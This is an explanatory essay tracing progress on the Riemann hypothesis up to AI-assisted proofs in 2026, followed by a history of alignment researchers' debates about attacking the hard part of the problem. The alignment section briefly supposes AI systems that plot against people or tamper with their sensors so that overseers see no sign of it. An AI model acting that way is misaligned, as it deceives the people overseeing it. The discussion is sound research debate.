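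The hypothesis therefore implies that the number of primes up to any given point differs from its expected value by about as little as possible. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error there cannot be more than about 1.1 million.

If ρ is a nontrivial zero, then so is 1 − ρ. Such a zero to the left of the critical line would have a partner to the right, so a proof only has to exclude zeros with real part greater than 1/2.

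### Counting zeros on the line

In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that no zero of ζ has real part 1. This is enough to show that the error in the estimate becomes negligible compared with the number of primes. Connes's survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (February 2026) explains the idea behind Hadamard's proof. If ζ were zero at 1 + it, the numbers p^(−it) for the primes p would have to cluster around −1. Their squares, p^(−2it), would then cluster around 1, which would make ζ infinite at 1 + 2it. But ζ is infinite only at 1.

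Later mathematicians extended the zero-free region slightly to the left, but it narrows higher up the plane. Until October 2026 nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width.

Others counted the zeros on the critical line. Rotating the values of ζ along this line gives a real-valued function Z(t), and ζ has a zero on the line wherever Z changes sign. Riemann also had a formula for the number of zeros up to height T, on or off the line, which is roughly (T/2π) log(T/2πe) + 7/8. For T = 100 it gives 29.0. Z changes sign 29 times up to that height, so every zero up to height 100 is on the line. By 2021 a computer had confirmed the hypothesis this way up to height 3 × 10¹².

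Numerical evidence can mislead. In every case anyone has computed, the logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes. Yet in 1914 John Littlewood proved that the error changes sign infinitely often, and the best estimates put the first change around 10³¹⁶.

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line. In 1942 Atle Selberg proved that a positive share of all the zeros lie there, by multiplying ζ by a second function that damps its largest values. Norman Levinson chose that function better and reached one third in 1974, and Brian Conrey reached two fifths the same way in 1989. Others then raised the share to just over 5/12 (41.6%), which remained the record until August 2026.

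Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not settle the Riemann hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could still lie off it. Perfect squares, for example, make up 0% of the whole numbers in the long run, although there are infinitely many of them.

### The hope of translating a geometric proof

André Weil compared his proof for curves over finite fields to part of a Rosetta stone. In Connes's account, the Greek text at the bottom is Riemann's theory of surfaces, which mathematicians understand best. The middle text is the geometry of curves over finite fields, where Weil proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. The hieroglyphs at the top are the whole numbers. Grothendieck's schemes strengthened the comparison by describing all three as one-dimensional spaces. Translating Weil's proof from the middle text to the top one would prove the original hypothesis.

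Weil's proof used the surface of pairs and the Frobenius map, neither of which has an obvious counterpart for the whole numbers. The whole numbers have no Frobenius map, and the usual way of forming pairs from them just gives back the whole numbers.

Weil found a partial substitute. He showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain quadratic form, written in terms of primes, is never negative. This form plays the role of the squared lengths in his proof for curves. Each of its values involves only finitely many primes, which Connes finds striking because one would expect to need all of them at once.

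Connes used this form in his survey to propose a strategy. Using only the primes below 13, he computed approximations to the first fifty zeros, with errors between about 10⁻³ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. He proved that such approximations always lie on the critical line. The hypothesis would follow if these approximations converged to the true zeros as more primes were included, but he could not show that they do. He also warned that the hypothesis has over a hundred equivalent formulations, which, like a "black hole", can pull in anyone who tries to solve the problem.

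In 1973 Hugh Montgomery worked out how the spacings between zeros should be distributed, and mentioned his formula to the physicist Freeman Dyson while visiting the Institute for Advanced Study. Dyson recognised it from the theory of random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of large atomic nuclei. The match has since held up in very large computations. It suggested many conjectures about ζ but did not lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Montgomery's technique, however, became important in August 2026.

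### August 2026: a by-product

Claude's figure of 67.2% came from a direct attack on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked for another attempt, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model with separate assignments, for a day and a half.

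The result combines Weil's quadratic form with Montgomery's work. A quadratic form can be positive in some directions and negative in others. Each simple zero on the line contributes one positive direction, and each pair of zeros placed symmetrically on either side of it contributes one positive and one negative direction. Other mathematicians had recently shown that Montgomery's technique works without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can inspect the directions one at a time, but the technique gives the sum of the form's eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, and the second sum is 4/3 times the first.

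That forces many eigenvalues to be positive. If some numbers add up to 12 and their squares add up to 16, at least 12²/16 = 9 of them must be positive. Suppose p symmetric pairs among 12 zeros are off the line. The form then has at most 12 − p positive directions. It must have at least 9, so p is at most 3, and at least six of the 12 zeros are on the line. A sharper version of the argument raises the proportion from one half to 67.2%.

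Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one of the subagents. The Claude instance in charge, not a person, had instructed it to bound the number of zeros off the line using the form's negative directions. Within three and a half hours, the subagent had found that this approach did not work and had obtained a result from the same form by another route. The result was a by-product of both the subagent's abandoned assignment and the larger project, which failed.

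Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Other mathematicians still improved the result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri and a paper by Knausgård that raises the share to 67.35%. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) derived the bound from ideas in two papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, and asked whether someone could have combined them 26 years earlier. If so, specialists missed the combination while they worked to raise the old record by fractions of a percent.

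### October 2026: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results produced by an internal AI model. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of ζ stay a fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) gives the exact statement: neither ζ nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part greater than 7/8. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of ζ that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

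The theorem limits the error in counting primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ this is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Most applications only need the error to be smaller than x by some fixed power of x, however small. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that "the vast majority" of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker version.

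Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would require new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called this one "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques were his and Radziwiłł's. Their best-known joint result is a theorem on cubic Gauss sums, which Kummer had studied in the 1840s, and they could prove it only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Some of the tools used in the new proof therefore probably came from work that assumed a stronger statement than the one it established.

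Within weeks, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the bound of 7/8 by feeding it back into OpenAI's argument, which removed a loss in one step, and then repeating the process with the new bound. This did not reach 1/2. A different argument, in *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), excludes only zeros with real part above 599/600. Its author supplied the idea, and an OpenAI model wrote the first proof.

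Experts still thought a resolution of the full hypothesis was far away. Terence Tao said on a podcast in October that it was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI systems might make further progress around 2050. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the central forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035 a few days before Alpöge's announcement.

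### November 2026: from a bound on primes to the zeros

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to all Dirichlet L-functions. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Several independently written checking programs accepted it within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he checked both versions and found no errors.

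The last part of the argument is the easiest to follow. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The proof uses a sum over prime powers from which one subtracts its expected size:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For y = 10 the sum over prime powers is 9.11 and the other terms come to −7.25, so G(10) is 1.86. Like ψ, this function is a sum of waves, one for each zero:

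G(y) = log 2π + Σ y^ρ/(ρ(1 − ρ)),

apart from a small term that dies away as y grows. Since log 2π is about 1.84, the waves at y = 10 add up to only about 0.02. If all the zeros are on the critical line, the waves can never add up to more than 0.0462 × √y, which is 0.15 for y = 10.

Alpöge and Claude showed that, for any small positive number ε, sums like G cannot rise above roughly y^(1/2+ε). They did not show that these sums cannot fall far below zero, but an upper bound is enough because a wave swings up as far as it swings down. A zero with real part 0.6 would sooner or later push G above y^0.55.

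Suppose first that G(y) is at most Cy^θ for every y, where C is a constant. The difference Cy^θ − G(y) is then never negative, so the theorem of Landau's that Deligne used in his proof of the last Weil conjecture applies. It concerns the Mellin transform, an integral that turns a function of y into a function of s. Landau proved that if a function is never negative, the rightmost singularity of its transform is on the real axis. Here, every zero ρ of ζ gives the transform a pole at s = ρ, a point where the transform is infinite. Since ζ has no zeros on the real axis between 0 and 1, the transform has no poles to the right of θ, and so ζ has no zeros there.

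The actual bound is weaker in two respects. It applies to certain combinations of sums like G, and only in windows from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof handles these limits. The combinations have positive weights, so the poles belonging to a zero cannot cancel. A high derivative of the Mellin transform depends mostly on values of y near a chosen size, which can be placed inside a window. A zero to the right of the line would make this derivative larger than the bound allows. The symmetry between ρ and 1 − ρ then excludes zeros to the left.

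### Where the upper bound comes from

Upper bounds on the number of primes are often easier to prove than lower bounds, because a positive whole number is at least as large as the product of the different primes that divide it. Pafnuty Chebyshev used this fact in the 1850s. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and every prime between 10 and 20 must divide that number. The product of those primes, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189, therefore cannot exceed 184,756. In general, if many primes must divide a number that is not too big, that number gives an upper bound on how many of those primes there are.

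In one of the early steps that Alpöge lists, dated 9 October, he and Claude differentiated a theta function, a series whose exponents are squares, many times at a special point. After suitable scaling, the result is divisible by high powers of certain primes. The final proof is far more elaborate, but its bound seems to be one-sided for a similar reason.

To get a bound as strong as the Riemann hypothesis requires, they needed a counterpart of Stepanov's polynomial, which vanishes to a multiplicity of about √q at every solution, where q is the size of the finite field. A function vanishes to multiplicity 3 at a point if it and its first two derivatives are zero there. Over the whole numbers, defining multiplicity this way would mean something like differentiating a whole number, which has no obvious meaning.

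The proof uses theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. Automorphic forms are functions with many symmetries, and modular forms are the simplest examples. A theta lift multiplies an automorphic form by a theta function and integrates, which produces a new automorphic form with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in a chain plays the role of one more order of vanishing. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which matches Stepanov's √q. Alpöge said this step was the most likely to astonish other mathematicians, and added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

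The chain also needs Galois representations and bounds of the kind found in Iwasawa theory, two of the subjects that Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. How these fit together is still hard to explain. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, already runs to 265 pages. It deduces the hypothesis for ζ from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that needs the bound only on average, at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but it too leaves out the proof of the arithmetic bound. In early December mathematicians therefore had readable proofs that the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but the full proof of the bound existed only in Lean.

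### Alpöge's route

Alpöge has said that as a student he secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. He had also helped to check Claude's August result. His account of these plans dates from the day of the announcement, and successful people tend to remember their plans as clearer than they were. The sequence of steps in 2026 is more reliable, because Claude compiled it by searching their records. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it runs from 6 October to 16 November.

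The first entry is a proof, in OpenAI's release of 6 October, that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions extremely close to 1. The release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which already excludes such zeros, so the result was redundant as a theorem. But Alpöge recognised its method as Stepanov's with no multiplicity, and saw that adding multiplicity might lead much further.

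The other idea came from a toy setting. Alpöge found a short new proof of Weil's and Deligne's theorems over finite fields, which starts from an equation of the form

qN = Mᵏ + R.

Here M is a sum over the field of q elements that one wants to bound, such as the error term in a count of points, and N is a similar sum over a shape in k dimensions. Applying Fourier analysis k times shows that the remainder R = qN − Mᵏ is not much larger than the k-th power of √q. Both N and Mᵏ are sums of eigenvalues of the Frobenius map, but with opposite signs, so none of the eigenvalues cancel in the subtraction and all of them appear in R. Since R is small, they are all small. Taking the k-th root and letting k grow removes the remaining excess, as in Deligne's proof, and leaves the bound √q.

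Alpöge wanted to combine these two ideas for ordinary primes. He steered the work towards automorphic forms, which seemed the nearest equivalent of the toy setting. Once they had found a version of multiplicity two there, he was confident that more theta lifts would give more multiplicity. From that point Claude, in his words, "far outpaced" him. He admits that he has little command of the kind of automorphic forms the proof depends on, and that he announced the proof before mastering the mathematics around it.

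Of the five indirect routes to solving a problem, this case best fits solving it first in a toy setting. The proof also relies on peripheral work and general theory, since the people who developed theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory mostly had other goals. Direct work on ζ had reduced the problem to a bound on primes, using tools from Landau's time, but the century of counting zeros on the line does not seem to have supplied the main inequality. Stepanov's elementary method finally carried over from Weil's middle text, on function fields, to the top one, on number fields. It does not need the surface of pairs that people had spent decades trying to translate.

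Alpöge's aim, however, was direct throughout. By October he was working on the Riemann hypothesis itself, and he and Claude devised the chain of lifts for it. His plan to learn every relevant tool worked only in part, because the proof ended up in an area he did not know well. His breadth mattered earlier, when he recognised an old method inside a redundant theorem and chose where to look for its counterpart. Sumner's request in August, which left all the mathematical choices to Claude, did not lead to a proof. This may be evidence that Alpöge's guidance made the difference, but it is weak, because the OpenAI argument did not yet exist in August and the version of Claude may have changed.

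In March Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second half of that prediction has held up better. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* automatically sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers 12 fields, more than any of the others, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the sorting is rough. A proof by Claude may also draw on more fields than it needs, and the shorter versions should show how many are necessary.

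### Other AI proofs and the objection about understanding

The other famous proofs of 2026 arose more directly. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point of infinite speed, in finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a singularity by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but only with an external force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work for about 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction. It then set some 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof with a smooth force. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, adds that OpenAI fed the Euler result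 back into the search. This was a direct attack that started with an easier case and followed a strategy people had devised for the same problem. Matrix multiplication was also attacked directly. Andreas Maier reported in November that OpenAI, which had published a faster method in October, had proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows like n^2.25. Many researchers had expected n², so part of the answer, as with the quintic, was that what they hoped for is impossible.

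On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. William Thurston, whose larger conjecture led to the proof of Poincaré's, had expressed the underlying view in an essay that Boston Review quotes: "what mathematicians are accomplishing is to advance human understanding of mathematics."

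The Riemann hypothesis might seem to confirm the objection. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Claude's attempt to write it out in prose had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. The loss could be large, because much of the hypothesis's value came from the attempts to prove it. Connes credits those attempts with inspiring whole theories, from the geometry of finite fields to the links with random matrices. If a machine had given Hilbert an unreadable proof in 1900, he would have had his answer about primes, but mathematicians would have had less reason to develop those theories.

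But understanding can also come after a proof. Number theorists worked through the main ideas of OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. Sernau's version of the full proof came five days after the original and is less than half a percent as long. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. Weil's proof for curves was also hard to follow until Arthur Mattuck, John Tate and Grothendieck simplified it using general theorems that Weil did not have in the 1940s.

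## The advice to attack the hard part of alignment, 2018–2026

Unlike the mathematicians who worked on the Riemann hypothesis, who agreed about what they had to prove, alignment researchers disagree about which part of their problem is the hard part. Since 2018 they have also argued about how to approach it, mostly in essays and comments on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some started from simplified puzzles with no visible connection to AI safety. Others came to think that most of their colleagues' indirect approaches were ways of avoiding the problem.

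### Cannonballs before rockets

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a fictional dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, set in a world where engineers can build rockets but nobody has discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, a mathematician, warns that a rocket aimed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso doubts this and suggests aiming at where the Moon will be on the day of arrival, adding fins, or letting the pilot steer.

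Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will fly to the Moon in a cannonball. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the problem, because anyone who could really plan a Moon landing would find it easy.

Newton's laws make it easy to explain an orbit. A cannonball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the surface of a round Earth curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore never gets any closer to the ground. This doesn't help with designing an engine, but the same laws give the path to the Moon.

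Beth also defends working on idealised problems, arguing that if a problem is precise, one person can claim a design will do something and another can show that it won't. Someone with a huge flowchart of gears and rudders can always reply that their rocket won't have that flaw, and nobody can prove them wrong. Her institute also studies how to add up many tiny vectors, which is the beginning of calculus, because several of its other projects were stuck without a method for doing so.

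Both projects represent MIRI's own research. The cannonball that keeps returning to its starting point represents "tiling agents", the question of how an AI system could be sure that the successors it builds will behave as it does. The tiny vectors represent logical uncertainty, the question of how to reason before working out all the consequences of what one knows.

Readers found weaknesses in the analogy. One pointed out that it omits the main reason for solving the problem in advance. Rocket engineers can miss the Moon and try again, whereas MIRI feared that the first failure of a very capable AI might leave no chance for a second attempt. The same reader noted that Beth knows where the Moon is. A theory that could predict an advanced AI's behavior would still not tell its designers what the AI should aim at. Another weakness is that the dialogue persuades partly because we already know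 that the cannonball is the right puzzle. Beth does not know this, and she admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions are important. She thinks all one can do is take the next tractable problem that seems confusing and hope to be less confused afterwards.

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two MIRI researchers, defended a similar approach that year at the end of a series on embedded agency. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game, but a real agent is part of the world it has to reason about. Garrabrant and Demski asked how such an agent could weigh its options, model its surroundings and build trustworthy successors.

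MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) explains why the series presented these questions as intellectual puzzles rather than steps in a plan to make AI safe. Most of the puzzles don't correspond directly to a particular way an AI might fail. The more general concern is that the basic concepts people use to think about agency break down when the agent is part of its world, and that developers might still rely on those concepts when they build very powerful systems. Ordinary work on capabilities might not fix the concepts, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, which required no understanding of agency.

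The essay makes a narrower claim for curiosity than admirers of undirected research usually do. The ultimate reason for choosing these questions is still AI risk. But someone who always asks whether a result will be useful is tempted to build on shaky premises to reach a conclusion sooner, and curiosity encourages people to recheck their assumptions and look at what they have left out. Garrabrant and Demski thus recommended an indirect method for the same aim as the people who later told newcomers to be more direct.

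### Ngo's test from the history of science

In spring 2022 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to judge research directions based on famous discoveries. He argued that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners need not believe that the insight solves the problem, but they should see that it is the type of idea that would matter a great deal if true. His examples included Einstein's ideas that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. He also cited Newton, Darwin and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

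He admitted there were exceptions. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machines, a reader could reasonably have wondered whether they were more than a complicated mess. Physicists at first saw the quantisation of energy as a trick to make their equations work.

Ngo thought the test mattered more in alignment than in ordinary machine learning, where people can try new algorithms fairly loosely because improvements show up in measurements. In his view, the training that makes a system more intelligent will also tend to make it misaligned unless someone does something unusual to separate the two. A researcher who keeps adjusting a plan without a powerful insight is then more likely to reach a plan whose flaw nobody can see than one that works. Ngo reviewed the existing proposals and found none with an insight strong enough for the hard version of the problem.

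Ngo asked researchers to state which part of a proposal is meant to solve the hard part of alignment, or else admit that the proposal is meant for a world in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy. His example was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. ELK would train a "reporter" alongside an AI model to reveal what the model knows, even when its sensors or outputs are misleading. For some time Ngo could not work out how the plan would match the model's concepts to human ones. When he asked, Christiano's main answer was that this might be easy.

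Adam Shimi, who had written *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, replied that the test was too strict. He predicted that a few steps before most of Ngo's cases, one could find a crucial idea that did not look like a big insight. Scientists often rely on clumsy or incorrect models and discard them once they have better ones. Shimi also accused Ngo of a double standard for judging Einstein and Darwin by their finished theories but Turing by his first definitions. Some ideas look compelling only to people who have already accepted the theory they led to. Galileo, for example, had to change what people meant by rest and motion before a moving Earth made sense.

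Ngo replied that Einstein and Darwin had their insights long before their mature theories, in Darwin's case decades before. But he liked the point about productive mistakes, and said he would be happy if his essay's only effect were to make people distinguish between "this idea may be big enough to solve alignment" and "I have very little traction, but this is the best thing I've got". A beginner can meet this much weaker demand while working on something very remote from the hard part, provided they are honest about it.

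The engineer Eric Drexler rejected the comparison with science. He argued that alignment is an attempt to make something, and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. In spaceflight, for example, nobody could have pointed to the part that solved the hard problem. But the engineers of the 1960s already had the mechanics that Beth lacks in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Drexler's example therefore supports him only if alignment researchers already have the equivalent of Newton's laws, and MIRI denied that they do.

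### Wentworth's and Soares's case for directness

In July 2022 John Wentworth put the direct view as practical advice in *Principles for alignment agency projects*. He wrote that the most common failure among alignment researchers is to look for clever ways to avoid doing hard things. Most often, he said, they propose to leave the hard parts to a future AI and only try to align that AI. Others argue that there is no time to solve the hard parts, so plans must do without them, and some go into recruiting in the hope that somebody else will solve them.

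Wentworth gave two arguments against trying to get around a hard part. A failed attempt leaves the field no closer to solving it, and he thought this was why alignment research seldom builds on earlier work. He also thought newcomers could save several years by not making such attempts. Watching naive ideas fail helps researchers identify the hard parts, since an obstacle that keeps reappearing is probably one of them. But someone who knows an obstacle well enough to try to avoid it has already learned most of what they can from such failures.

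He did not expect anyone to solve a hard part in one step. He thought a project should begin with an intuitive story about what the researchers are looking for, and that most of the work is turning the story's vague concepts into definitions that make its argument correct. He also advised researchers to examine the inside of a trained network as well as its behaviour. A commenter drew a parallel with P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Theorists know that they cannot settle it with methods that treat algorithms as black boxes.

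Wentworth called the hard parts "Hamming problems", after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who used to ask colleagues why they were not working on the most important problems in their fields. But Hamming also held that a problem is important because one has a reasonable attack on it, not because of its consequences. He did not count time travel as an important problem, because nobody had any idea how to begin. A reader quoted this condition in reply to *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post with advice similar to Wentworth's, and argued that solving easier versions of a hard part prepares the tools and intuition for it and helps people choose among formulations whose differences are not apparent at first. Another participant thought that starting with the hardest part and requiring a reasonable attack were complementary rules. They are complementary as advice to keep in mind,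 but someone who has no reasonable attack on the hardest part still has to decide which rule to follow first.

Wentworth's own readers raised two other difficulties. One asked what to do if the hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, since an impossibility proof often shows only that the problem needs to be restated. Another defended "cheats", solutions that work without anyone solving each sub-problem individually. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to 99 by pairing 1 with 99, 2 with 98 and so on, which gives 49 pairs that each sum to 100 and a leftover 50, or 4,950. Machine learning is a cheat in this sense, because it produces programs for tasks that nobody knows how to program. The reader agreed with Wentworth that finding a good cheat requires knowing where the hard parts are, but expected that the solution to alignment would have to be a cheat.

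A few days later Soares went through the main plans in the field and asked of each whether its success would solve what he saw as the central problem, keeping a system pointed at a chosen goal as its abilities generalise. He sorted the plans by how they dealt with it:

- Some missed it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and others hoped to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could simply ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that this presupposes a way to keep a system aimed at truthfulness. Nobody knew how to keep one aimed even at making diamonds, which are much easier to define.
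- Some assumed it away. He thought ELK relied on the model's abilities coming mostly from gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that training consists of. Humans acquired most of their technology through culture and not through their genes, and an AI might likewise gain abilities in a way the reporter could not follow.
- Some went around it. Drexler proposed many narrow AI services in place of one general system. Soares expected either that the services would be too weak to matter or that one of them would contain the whole problem.
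- A few attacked it. Wentworth was looking for a common mathematical format for concepts, which might let people find and select the concepts inside an alien mind. Soares did not expect this to work, but was glad that it would solve a large part of the problem if it did.

Garrabrant's work also counted as an attack, although the 2018 essay had warned readers not to look for direct lines to safety. For Soares, then, "attacking" a problem did not have to involve today's AI models, or even AI. Stuart Armstrong's work on training systems to handle ambiguous goals dealt more directly with real systems but got less credit. In one of his tests, an image classifier was trained on faces whose expressions always matched their captions, then shown a smiling face with the word "SAD" written on it. The classifier was supposed to notice the conflict and ask a person which feature mattered. Armstrong said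 that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had run their course, at least temporarily, and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. Soares thought the method worth using but largely unrelated to the central problem.

Soares endorsed much of the other work and did not ask everyone to work on the hard part. His complaint was about the proportion of effort going to it. He would think the odds might be good if a hundred largely unrelated plans were aimed at the central problem, even if he doubted each one. Suppose each plan independently has a 1% chance of success. With a hundred plans, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but with five it is only about 5%. The benefit depends on the plans being independent. If all hundred rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that any of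 them succeeds is at most 10%.

He summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He also estimated that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like Garrabrant's would take a century to produce enough understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares later came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on. They could not offer newcomers an example of a direct attack that was working, but this does not refute their advice, since they had always expected most attempts to fail.

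### Christiano's concrete difficulties

Christiano's long reply to Soares did not defend avoiding hard problems either. He advised finding the hardest concrete difficulties one can understand, trying to solve them, and not becoming too pessimistic about an approach until one can see fairly concretely where it gets stuck. A difficulty was concrete in his sense if one could describe an example of it and explain why it defeats a particular plan, even without formalizing it.

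Christiano's group worked this way every day. They wrote down specific ways a system's abilities might extend far beyond its training. For example, it might have learned a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, might carry out longer chains of logical deduction, or might keep learning by trial and error after its release. They then asked whether a proposed safety method would extend along with the ability, listed any gaps, and concentrated on those that known techniques seemed least likely to close. Christiano had not found an example that matched Soares's warning. The existing plans failed for more basic reasons, so he did not believe Soares had derived the central problem from a pattern of failures.

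Wentworth replied, in what he admitted was an uncharitable summary, that Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not the hard part. If it is, a method that handles only concrete difficulties will automatically fail. Wentworth thought that researchers soon notice similar obstacles in many plans, and that they should look for a definition that covers all these obstacles and mostly ignore plans that don't address them. He compared waiting until an obstacle can be stated exactly to claiming to have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial has finished.

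Christiano compared himself to a cryptographer trying to prevent man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly relays and reads the messages between two people. A sceptic objects to the cryptographer that the real difficulty is the general one of making systems secure, and that fixing a known attack ignores the unknown ones. Christiano thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on specific risks, and look for a deeper pattern only after they have seen several. Another reader found the analogy incomplete because a cryptographer's model may contain a mistaken assumption. A cryptographer who considers only ordinary computers, for example, will miss attacks by quantum computers.

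The disagreement was smaller than its tone suggests. Christiano agreed that someone who senses a deep problem should attack simple instances of it, much as Beth studies cannonballs. When someone could not produce an instance, Soares and Wentworth concluded that the hard part was still to be understood, while Christiano saw a reason to doubt that it existed. Another commenter warned that one could spend any amount of time trying to state a part of the problem that does not exist.

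In August 2022 another essay questioned the choice of simplified problems. Soares had treated an AI that reliably makes diamonds as a stepping stone, but the essay argued that this problem is not guaranteed to have a natural, compact solution. Some people do care about diamonds, so the question of how they came to care must have an answer, which makes it a safer place to start. The essay's advice was to begin with something that exists, even if it seems further from AI.

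### The streetlight

By the end of 2024 Wentworth had given up hope that the field would turn to the hard parts by itself. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), which he called a postmortem, opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are doing the same, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how this happened.

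Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress and gets more funding. The field therefore keeps Bob and loses Alice, even if his results have no bearing on the hard part. Suppose fifty people start on hard problems and fifty on easy ones. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each year, then after two years about 40 people remain on the easy problems and perhaps one on the hard ones. Wentworth notes that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so the model doesn't show that the field's choices are wrong.

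He suggests that a similar selection happens at companies. The head of an AI laboratory who wants both to win the race to powerful AI and to have a safety strategy will probably choose the expert whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing.

Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. Carol, who is also studying ELK, notices that a system might tamper with its sensors so thoroughly that no signal would reveal it. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on sensors, but she sees no way to start, flinches, and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, perhaps that her simplified version will make useful progress at the margin, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. He thinks it is useless to argue her out of one justification because she will find another.

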